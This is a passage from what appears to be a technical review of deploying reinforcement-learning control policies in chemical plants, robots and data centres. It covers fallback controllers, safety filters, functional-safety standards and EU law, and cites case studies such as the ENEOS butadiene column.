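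A transfer in the other direction can happen in stages. Sha and colleagues describe a system that first feeds live inputs to a new software unit and monitors its outputs without using them. Once those outputs have settled, the system switches the old unit off and the new one on. The monitoring period also gives the new unit time to build up any internal memory it needs, which matters for a policy whose inputs include recent history.

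### Handing control back

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it has taken over (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). This is safe, but wasteful if the trigger was a brief sensor fault. Newer designs can return control to the policy. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module does this when the system is safe and stable.

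The condition for returning control to the policy should be stricter than the condition for handing it to the fallback. If the fallback takes over at 83.5 °C and returns control at 83.4 °C, the policy will probably push the tank straight back up, and the two controllers will keep alternating. Engineers might require the temperature to stay below 75 °C for an hour before the policy resumes. The fallback at the ETA Research Factory returned control as soon as the buffer temperature was back in its range, which suits a research trial better than a plant with sensitive equipment. A limit on the number of returns per day would also help, because waiting longer before each return won't fix a policy that repeatedly triggers the fallback.

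Phan and colleagues also retrain the policy while the fallback is in control, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake. Their case studies include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. On a plant, this is a problem because the policy that resumes control is no longer the one engineers tested. The enforcement layer may make that acceptable, but most sites would presumably want a person to approve the change.

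At the chiller plants, a person at Trane always had to switch the learned program back on. That seems sensible after a violation or an unexplained fault, but an automatic return is probably fine after a two-minute network failure.

### Why the safe response may not be to stop

Sha and colleagues recommend a separate safety controller for equipment that is not fail-safe, meaning that its failures can do damage. An aircraft is one example. The automatic ground collision avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* responds to danger with a set manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

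Many industrial actions are dangerous to abandon halfway. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) makes this point about industrial robots and advises engineers to define approved exit states. A robot holding a heavy part over a conveyor shouldn't let go when it loses permission to continue. If a policy loses control when a reactor has received half its ingredients, the safe response could be to finish the charge, add a diluent or cool the mixture, depending on the chemistry.

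Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes the withdrawal of permission from a fault. When permission is withdrawn, the equipment may be working perfectly and the next movement may be safe, but the program no longer has authority to make it. Engineers can test how the system responds by withdrawing permission at random moments, since a test that always stops the policy between batches would miss the difficult cases. They can then compare the result with the approved exit plan, and should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator.

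### The ENEOS butadiene column

The longest well-documented use of a learned policy on a chemical plant is at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. A distillation column there separates substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID control and more advanced conventional methods had failed to automate the job, partly because rain, snow and temperature changes kept disturbing the column.

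Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. Yokogawa supplied the policy and sponsored the article, and most other accounts come from Yokogawa. Both the article and those accounts describe the procedure in detail, but they should count as the supplier's and customer's own evidence.

The project began in August 2020, when the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR. The engineers built a simulator from design information and plant data, and trained the policy in it with FKDPP, an algorithm Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. They then examined how the policy would have responded to past operating data, including periods with problems. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

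For the next six months, the policy only proposed valve settings, which operators reviewed and typed into the control system if they accepted them. This tested the policy on the real column while a person approved every change. The process was slow, but it gave operators time to learn how the policy behaved.

Automatic control began on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. The policy set the valves directly, whereas most learned policies only choose setpoints for other controllers. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier", Sakura said. Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. The engineers had also planned how to respond to a malfunction, according to Yokogawa (2022).

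In Yokogawa's case study, a member of the plant's production team recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who were nervous at first and asked whether they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. An off switch alone is a weak safeguard because an operator may not be able to tell until later whether unfamiliar behaviour is a mistake or an improvement. The fixed limits didn't depend on the operator making that judgement.

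After the 35 days and a maintenance shutdown, the policy kept running for a full year, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C. The plant formally adopted it in March 2023. According to Sakura, it has been in use for more than four years with no problems related to the model. The policy keeps the liquid level within about 5% of its target, and the team would like to reach 2%.

The companies report using about 40% less steam than under manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the figure refers only to steam used to maintain the liquid level, so it isn't a 40% saving for the whole plant. The published accounts don't explain how the companies allowed for differences in weather or production between the periods compared.

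The accounts also differ on whether one policy ran throughout. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, but the case study reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If engineers updated the policy, the four-year record is still impressive, but the 35-day test and the following years would be evidence about different versions.

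There are no published figures on how often the fixed limits changed or blocked a command. The operating record could therefore reflect a very reliable policy that never needed the limits, or one whose commands they corrected every day. In either case, the record is good evidence that a plant can run a learned policy for years inside conventional protection, but not that the protection can be removed.

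The fallback also depends partly on operators. If the policy stops, the plant returns to normal operation, which for these valves used to mean an operator adjusting them every 15 minutes. ENEOS has cited the retirement of experienced staff as a reason to automate. After several years, fewer people may remember how to run the column by hand, so operators would need to practise taking over to keep the fallback usable.

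### From special project to standard function

Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a release dated 17 November, announces that AI functions are now standard in CENTUM, the company's main plant control system. The release's title lists "AI control" and "AI estimation". The new version went on sale two days later.

Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news report, describes how the policy runs as a block inside the field controller, the device that also executes ordinary control loops, and how operators monitor it like a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so the function could reach many plants that would never have started a research project.

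Running the policy on the field controller removes the need for a cloud connection, but it may also put the policy and the limits on its actions on the same hardware, where one fault could disable both. A safety instrumented system with its own sensors and logic would be unaffected by that fault, so it matters more as learned control becomes easier to install.

### What the standards require

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants. It requires enough separation between the ordinary control system and the safety instrumented system that a failure in the first doesn't compromise the second. Unless the ordinary system itself meets the standard, engineers must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours on average, and they can credit it with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most.

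A software filter on an ordinary controller falls under this cap. Even if it catches 999 out of 1,000 dangerous requests on a test bench, it can count as catching only nine out of ten in the plant's safety calculation. If it shares a sensor or processor with the policy, it may get no credit, because one fault could both create the danger and disable the protection. Suppose the policy would overheat the example tank once a year. With full credit for the filter, the calculated rate is once in ten years. If that is still too often, something independent, such as a rated trip, has to provide the rest of the reduction.

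A software filter is not by itself a rated safety system, even if its mathematics is sound. It would also need correct code, suitable hardware, sensors and actuators, a documented development process and regular tests. These requirements are fairly easy to meet for a rule that cuts the boiler's power at 85 °C, but much harder for a filter that solves an optimisation problem with a learned plant model. The current edition of IEC 61508 also doesn't permit artificial intelligence in safety functions.

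ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance rather than requirements on AI and functional safety. It classifies a use of AI partly by its relation to the safety function. The AI may make decisions within the function, or it may be outside the function and unable to affect it because engineers have segregated it and restricted its behaviour. It may also be outside the function but still able to affect it indirectly. A policy that chooses setpoints could belong to this last group if it makes the trip system act more often. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, which is intended to include requirements.

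### What the law requires

European law also treats components differently if they perform a safety function. The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Machinery that learns or acts autonomously must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. An independent limit on the policy's commands is a natural way to keep the machinery within that task and space.

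The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which Le Fil IA explains include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list doesn't cover chemical plants or refineries. Under an amendment adopted in July 2026, a system that only optimises, automates or controls quality counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. The duties for the listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028.

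How a policy that moves valves is classified will therefore depend on each site's hazard analysis. A plant with an independent trip can presumably argue more easily that a failed policy would cost money without endangering anyone. That would be hard to argue if the plant relies on the policy to keep it within a safety limit, even if it calls the policy an optimiser.

Governments have also issued non-binding guidance. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and partners in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, test AI systems before relying on them, and build in failsafes so that a failure doesn't disrupt critical operations. Japan's economy ministry has guidelines on evaluating the reliability of AI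 in plant safety. According to Yokogawa, two of the people behind the Yokkaichi trial had served on the committee that wrote them.

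## What enforcement costs and whether better training could replace it

An enforcement layer has a cost even when it works, because each correction replaces an action that the policy chose for its expected return. Comparing four returns on the real plant helps to separate the causes. J₀ is the best possible return without any limits. J_S is the best return that any policy can earn while respecting the limits. J_F is the best that any policy can earn through a particular enforcement layer F, and J is what the installed policy earns through F. The total loss is

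J₀ − J = (J₀ − J_S) + (J_S − J_F) + (J_F − J)

The first bracket is the loss from the limits themselves, which every safe controller incurs. The second is the loss from over-caution, since F may forbid some safe actions. The third is the loss from mismatch between F and a policy that doesn't plan for F's corrections. Better models and rules can reduce over-caution, and better training can reduce mismatch.

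### Over-caution, mismatch and computing time

Over-caution comes from overly strict rules and from safety margins. A margin of 2 °C at each end of the example tank's range leaves 36 of its 40 degrees usable, so the tank can store 10% less cheap heat for use in expensive hours. The loss varies a lot between processes. In the simulated batch processes described earlier, margins reduced the amount of product by almost nothing in one case and by 22% in the other.

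The boiler policy that ignored the three-hour minimum run is an example of mismatch. On the real boiler, it cost €3 a day more than a policy that planned longer runs under the same rule. The extra cost came from the policy's plan, so relaxing a margin would not have removed it.

Computing time matters less on a plant whose controller acts every five minutes than on a robot that acts hundreds of times a second. It can matter more during training than in operation. For the gas platform policy, a filter that took a tenth of a second per step would have added almost 17 hours to the 78 minutes of training.

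### Chattering near a limit

If a policy keeps pushing towards a limit, the corrections can make the equipment switch rapidly back and forth, which control engineers call chattering. Suppose the example tank has the adjustable 50 kW heater and the policy always requests full power. Every 15 minutes, the enforcement layer switches the heater off if full power would take the tank past 85 °C. Full power heats the tank by 1.5 °C in that time, and with the heater off it cools by 1 °C. From 84 °C, the tank goes to 83, 84.5, 83.5, 85 and back to 84 °C, then repeats. The heater switches about 77 times a day to deliver an average of 20 kW.

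A steady 20 kW would hold the tank at 85 °C without any switching. Projection would settle at that power because it reduces the power only as far as necessary. But methods that make the smallest possible correction can also chatter, especially on equipment with momentum. A standard predictive safety filter minimises only the change to the next action, so it can let a drone fly very close to a limit and then correct it sharply. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) reports that, with such a filter, the path of a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0, oscillated by 16.3 cm on average near the limit.

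Their remedy was to minimise the corrections over the next M steps together:

minimise Σ w(j)·‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², summed over j = 0 to M − 1

Here uⱼ is the planned action at step j, π(xⱼ) is the action the policy would output in the predicted state, and w(j) is a weight. The filter computes these outputs by running the policy on the filter's model of the drone. With M = 10, the filter intervened earlier and more gently, and the oscillation fell to 3.6 cm. The limits in the optimisation stay the same, so the original safety guarantee still applies.

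Chattering can threaten safety as well as wear out equipment. A filter's guarantee holds only if the model's error stays within an assumed bound, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that engineers may not have tested that bound with commands that change so rapidly. They advise against simply penalising fast changes in the command, because the filter would then also alter safe actions whenever fast changes were useful.

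Smoothing the commands is another option, but *ZAPS-DA* (2026) notes that it adds a delay proportional to the length of the smoothing window. Smoothing after enforcement can also weaken the correction. If the heater has run at 50 kW for four steps and the enforcement layer then commands 0, a five-step average would still send 40 kW. Engineers should therefore smooth the policy's request before the enforcement layer checks it.

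Neither remedy changes what the policy was trained to do. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to follow a reaching motion whose path ran through a ball. The filter stopped the hand, the gap between the hand and its target grew, and the policy responded by reaching forward again. The robot oscillated violently and pushed the ball away.

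### Filtering a finished policy

The simplest arrangement is to train the policy without a filter and add one at deployment. Engineers can then change a limit without retraining and use the same filter for several policies. If the policy rarely outputs a forbidden action, the filter can have almost no effect on performance. The filter on the seven-joint Kinova arm, for example, made no measurable difference to the arm's normal motion.

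Enforcement can greatly reduce performance if the policy regularly works near its limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated four-legged robots. In one game, an attacker had to reach a line before time ran out and a defender had to stop it. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers trained policies with four common safety methods, then added a learned safety filter to the finished policies. They also trained policies with the filter in place from the start.

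| Training method | Games won without filter (%) | Games won with filter (%) | Games without own violation, no filter (%) | Games without own violation, with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending each run at a violation | 68.1 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Reward penalty | 51.4 | 41.6 | 68.9 | 76.6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 22.3 | 30.6 | 46.9 | 71.4 |
| Lagrangian | 63.0 | 49.5 | 67.6 | 75.7 |
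| Training with the filter | – | 77.5 | – | 87.9 |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four methods safer, but made three of the four win less often. The best method lost about a third of its wins and became no safer, although its results varied widely between training runs. The filter did less harm in a symmetric game, where each robot tried to reach the other's line. It raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points in either direction. The researchers explain that the policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing unsafe actions in some states.

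A game against an opponent is a harsher setting for a controller than most plants, because the opponent exploits any hesitation. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from process control. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Shell, simulated a reactor that makes a polymer and gives off heat. The controller had to start the reactor up or switch it between product grades by changing the coolant temperature and the feed of the chemical that starts the reaction. Above about 365 K, the reaction could run away.

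They trained two kinds of policy on simulated records from conventional controllers with randomly chosen gains. One copied the recorded actions, and the other used implicit Q-learning, which favours the recorded actions that led to better results. In operation, a separate network ĉ predicted the cost of each action, defined as the gap between the reactor's state and its targets. The program then moved each action a short way downhill on that cost:

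a′ = a − η·∇ĉ(s, a)

where ∇ĉ is the slope of the predicted cost with respect to the action and η is the step size. The network's structure makes the cost convex in the action, so moving downhill can't lead into a false minimum. The scores below run from 0 for the worst of the recorded runs to 100 for the best.

| Policy | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
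| Recorded controllers, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Copying | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Copying, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy but barely changed the strong policy's average score. It did, however, raise the score for the strong policy's worst start-up from 72.7 to 81.1. Post-processing can therefore sometimes raise performance rather than lower it, but better training had already produced most of the gain.

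The paper calls the correction a safety layer, but it alters safe actions too, and it lowers a predicted tracking error instead of enforcing a limit such as 365 K. It therefore isn't a safety filter in the sense used here. Durkin and colleagues suggest that the objective could include limit violations, but that would penalize violations without ruling them out.

A comparison of two cost networks suggests that prediction accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a model for corrections. An ordinary network predicted the cost much more accurately than a convex one, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, but corrections based on the convex network controlled the reactor more reliably. The two networks often gave opposite directions for adjusting the coolant temperature. A model can predict costs well from the plant's state alone and still be wrong about the effect of changing the action,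 which is the only thing a correction uses.

### Training with the filter in place

Training with the filter lets the policy experience the corrections and plan around them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that in principle this eliminates the performance loss. The paper calls a filter perfect if it replaces every unsafe request with a safe action and leaves safe requests unchanged. An action is safe only if every possible outcome leaves the plant in the largest possible safe set.

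The reasoning behind the result is short. A perfect filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy earns just as much with the filter as without it. The best filtered return is therefore at least J_S. And whatever a policy requests, only safe actions reach the equipment, so the best filtered return can't be more than J_S. This means that

J_F = J_S

and over-caution costs nothing. If training also finds the best policy in the filtered environment, mismatch costs nothing either. The policy needs no information about how the filter works.

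The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set, the plant's behaviour and the rewards do not change over time, the same filter stays in place after training, and the learning algorithm would converge without a filter. The four rules for the example tank are a perfect filter because the tank's behaviour is known exactly. With the wider margins for an uncertain heating rate, the rules forbid a start at 66 °C. If the boiler actually heats the tank by 6 °C an hour, that start would be safe, so the filter is no longer perfect and J_F may be below J_S. Real plants also foul and age, so their behaviour changes over time.

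Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test problems. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each requested action followed by an emergency stop, and passed the action only if the car could stop safely. The other used a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe.

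The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task across five training runs. The neural filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Policies trained with the filters scored at least as well as those trained without them, and on the circle task the simulating filter led to clearly higher scores. The simulating filter depended on a correct simulation of the car and on the car being safe when stopped, and many plants meet neither condition.

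Wu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested the approach on real robots in September 2026. Their simulated policies won 77.5% of the attack-and-defence games without any penalty for being corrected, as the table above shows. On a real Unitree Go2 robot playing against a person, the policy completed its task in 7 of 10 rounds as attacker and avoided violations in 8. As defender, it completed its task in 7 of 10 and avoided violations in 9. These were the best overall results of the five methods tested, but violations in three of 20 short rounds would be far too many for a plant. The filter was a learned approximation, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply.

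Mohnot and colleagues found that switching the filter on during training was not enough for their humanoid. The policy's inputs didn't include the obstacles, so it couldn't prepare for a correction before the first one happened. They therefore added inputs for the distance to the nearest limit, how fast the robot was approaching it, and which changes to the action would move the robot away from it. The policy also received the filter's recent corrections, and the reward penalized large corrections and requested actions that the filter would have to change.

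In simulation, this reduced the time spent in violation by 91% for one existing policy and 21% for another, compared with training with only the filter on. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, violation time fell by 83% compared with a baseline that had continued training without these additions. An operator had to stop the baseline in 5 of 10 trials and the improved policy in none. Some violations remained because the filter could relax its limits when it found no solution.

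The four-legged robots probably managed without such inputs because they could already observe their opponent and their own position on the field. A plant policy may be in the humanoid's situation when operators change a limit. It can plan for the new limit only if the limit is an input that varied during training.

### Policies that depend on being corrected

A policy trained with a filter may learn very little about safety, because a forbidden request can earn the same reward as the permitted action that replaces it. A heater policy that always requests full power can therefore be as optimal, in the theorem's sense, as one that requests exactly the power the filter allows.

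In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in a simulation where a disc had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with and without a filter based on control barrier functions, and with and without a penalty for unsafe requests. Each figure is the share of 1,000 random test layouts in which the disc reached its goal.

| Training | With filter in operation (%) | Without filter in operation (%) |
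|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4 |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

The policy trained with only the filter did very well until the researchers removed the filter. It then did worse than a policy that never had any protection. Adding the penalty almost eliminated this dependence on the filter.

If the policy trained with the enforcement layer, the plant's fallback controller should take over when the layer fails or goes offline for maintenance. A year of perfect operation with the layer doesn't show that the policy can run alone, even for an hour. Dependence on the layer also changes the earlier failure calculation. If a policy makes ten times as many dangerous requests, the layer must miss a tenth as large a share of them to keep the same failure rate.

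Penalizing the policy for corrections during training is useful even if the filter will always be present. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists several versions of this penalty, including a fixed amount for each correction and an amount proportional to the size of the correction. A filter can also speed up training by keeping the policy from wasting time on unsafe actions.

### Training the limits in and removing the filter

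Yang and colleagues go further and remove the filter after training. During training, the filter changes an unsafe velocity command v to the nearest safe one, v_safe, and the reward gains the extra term

min(c, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Here c is negative if the policy's command breaks the barrier condition, and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The last two terms together are zero if the filter doesn't change the command, and approach −1 as the correction gets larger. Training therefore uses the result of the safe action and also penalizes the policy for requesting an unsafe one.

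They tested the resulting policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid with no filter running. The robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to move straight at them. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors, including steps 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the method, the robot caught its feet on those steps and stumbled. These demonstrations did not include enough repeated trials to estimate a failure rate.

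The stairs show an advantage of training the limits into the policy. The robot had no sensor that could detect the steps, so a filter could not have located the next one during operation. The simulator had the positions of the steps, and training could use them to teach the policy how to place the robot's feet. A plant may have similar limits, such as a limit on the temperature at a hot spot inside a reactor that no instrument measures. Training can account for such a limit if the simulator models it well, whereas an enforcement layer can only check an estimate.

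Yang and colleagues also argue that noise in a robot's estimate of its own position makes a filter less useful in operation, but that a policy can learn to act safely despite the noise. They tested policies without a filter while adding random disturbances to the simulated disc's motion. The policy trained with both a filter and a penalty succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with only a penalty.

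But the policy trained with both methods also did better when it kept its filter. Without disturbances, removing the filter lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 92.7%. With disturbances, the success rate with the filter was still 99.0%. Where a limit can be measured, these results favour both training the policy to respect it and keeping the filter.

### A data-centre policy without a safety filter

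Tests at a commercial data centre in China provide the best evidence from a working plant that a policy can manage without a safety filter. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms. Every five minutes, a policy set the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 air-cooling units. Over about 2,000 hours of tests in 2024, the researchers reported energy savings of 14–21% and no violations of safety or operating limits.

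One team trained entirely on logged data because experimenting on a live data centre was too risky and they thought accurate simulators were too hard to build. Meta avoided the same risk by training its cooling policy in a simulator, as *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes.

The only protection against overheating that Zhan and colleagues built into the policy itself was a penalty in the reward. For a cold-aisle temperature T and a threshold ρ of 25 °C, the penalty was proportional to

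ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))

The penalty is about 0.007 at 20 °C, 0.7 at 25 °C and 5 at 30 °C, so it starts to discourage high temperatures before they reach the threshold. The paper describes no filter that checked the policy's actions against the temperature limit and no automatic fallback. The researchers acknowledge that penalties may not be enough to ensure safety in some conditions.

However, the tests had several other safeguards:

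- The researchers evaluated candidate policies on logged data and inspected their outputs before letting any of them control the equipment.
- The data centre's operator at first allowed the policy to control only four units in each room, then six and finally all of them. The remaining units stayed under PID control.
- The program discarded faulty sensor data.
- It sent the equipment the average of the policy's current output and the previous four.

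The averaging is post-processing, although it doesn't enforce a temperature limit. A sudden change in the policy's output took 20 minutes to reach the equipment in full. This delay protects against a single bad output but would also slow the response to an emergency. When the policy controlled only four units, the other six or seven could presumably have compensated for some of its mistakes.

The largest savings, 20% and 21% with all units, also came from short runs of about 55 hours in one room and 24 hours in the other. In the main comparison, the policy saved 14–18% with four units and 16% with six. These figures cover the air-cooling units, which used only 4–6% as much power as the servers, but not the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The water supply showed no noticeable change in two before-and-after checks.

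If all 2,000 hours had been spent testing one unchanged policy, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its violation rate at 0.0015 an hour, or one violation every 28 days. But the tests covered two rooms and different numbers of units, so the bound for any one arrangement is higher.

The policy may also have rarely come near the limit. It saved energy mainly by running the fans more slowly and opening the water valves slightly more. In a two-day comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler than under PID control. On a small test rig, increasing the temperature penalty tenfold had little effect on energy use, whereas it would probably have increased energy use if the limit had been constraining the policy. An enforcement layer might therefore rarely have needed to change the policy's actions, and the trial can't show what would happen on a plant where the most profitable operating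 point is close to a limit.

Tests on the same rig, with 22 servers and one cooling unit, show that training on logs is not safe in general. The researchers ran each of several methods for six hours at three levels of server load, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Their own policy never exceeded the limit, but two other learned policies exceeded it so often that the researchers called the results unacceptable. One of these used conservative Q-learning, a popular method for training on logged data. Anyone who had chosen that method would have benefited from an enforcement layer.

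The data-centre trial is therefore good evidence that a carefully trained policy can run a process that tolerates errors without a safety filter. The system did use some post-processing, so the trial doesn't show that post-processing is unnecessary. Nor does it show that a plant where a violation could injure someone can do without independent protection.

### Would predictive control have been enough?

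Some plants could avoid much of this problem by using model predictive control instead of a learned policy. A predictive controller includes the limits in its plan, so there is no separate policy that keeps proposing forbidden actions. A predictive safety filter already contains most of such a controller. The main difference is that the filter minimises the change to the policy's action, while the controller minimises the plant's cost. For the example tank, a program could search directly for the cheapest daily schedule, because 24 hourly on/off decisions allow fewer than 17 million schedules.

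A learned policy makes more sense than predictive control when the full problem takes too long to optimise during operation, or when engineers can model the limits but not everything that affects performance. It can also succeed where other methods have failed, as ENEOS reports for its distillation column. Predictive control can violate limits when its model is wrong, as it often did in the simulated batch processes.

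Predictive control would probably have been enough for the small drone, since the filter was already planning its flight. It would likely have been enough for the simulated car too, if engineers had a model of the car's motion. Predictive control would be much harder to use against a human opponent or on stairs that the robot can't see. Wu and colleagues note that planning methods for contests against an opponent generally need known equations of motion and can take too long to compute.

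Predictive control suits the polymer reactor well. Durkin and colleagues call it the prevailing approach in industry and cite a polyethylene producer that used it, together with real-time optimisation, to shorten grade changes by 25–50% and raise throughput by 7%. But they compared their learned policies only with simpler controllers that had random tunings, some of them poor, so the results don't show that a plant with a good predictive controller would gain anything from a learned policy.

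Some direct evidence comes from data centres. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google used predictive control on a live server floor. After only a few hours of exploration, the system regulated temperature and airflow safely and more efficiently than the existing controllers. Lazic and colleagues call this an application of reinforcement learning because the program learned its model from data, so predictive control and reinforcement learning overlap.

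In Zhan and colleagues' test-rig comparison, their policy was more energy-efficient than this method. That result comes from six-hour runs on one cooling unit, and the predictive controller used a simple linear model that the researchers fitted themselves. In the commercial data centre, they compared their policy only with PID control, so predictive control might have achieved some or all of the same savings. Another conventional method, classical gradient-based optimisation, suits the smooth physics of cooling systems but is missing from research on data-centre cooling, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).
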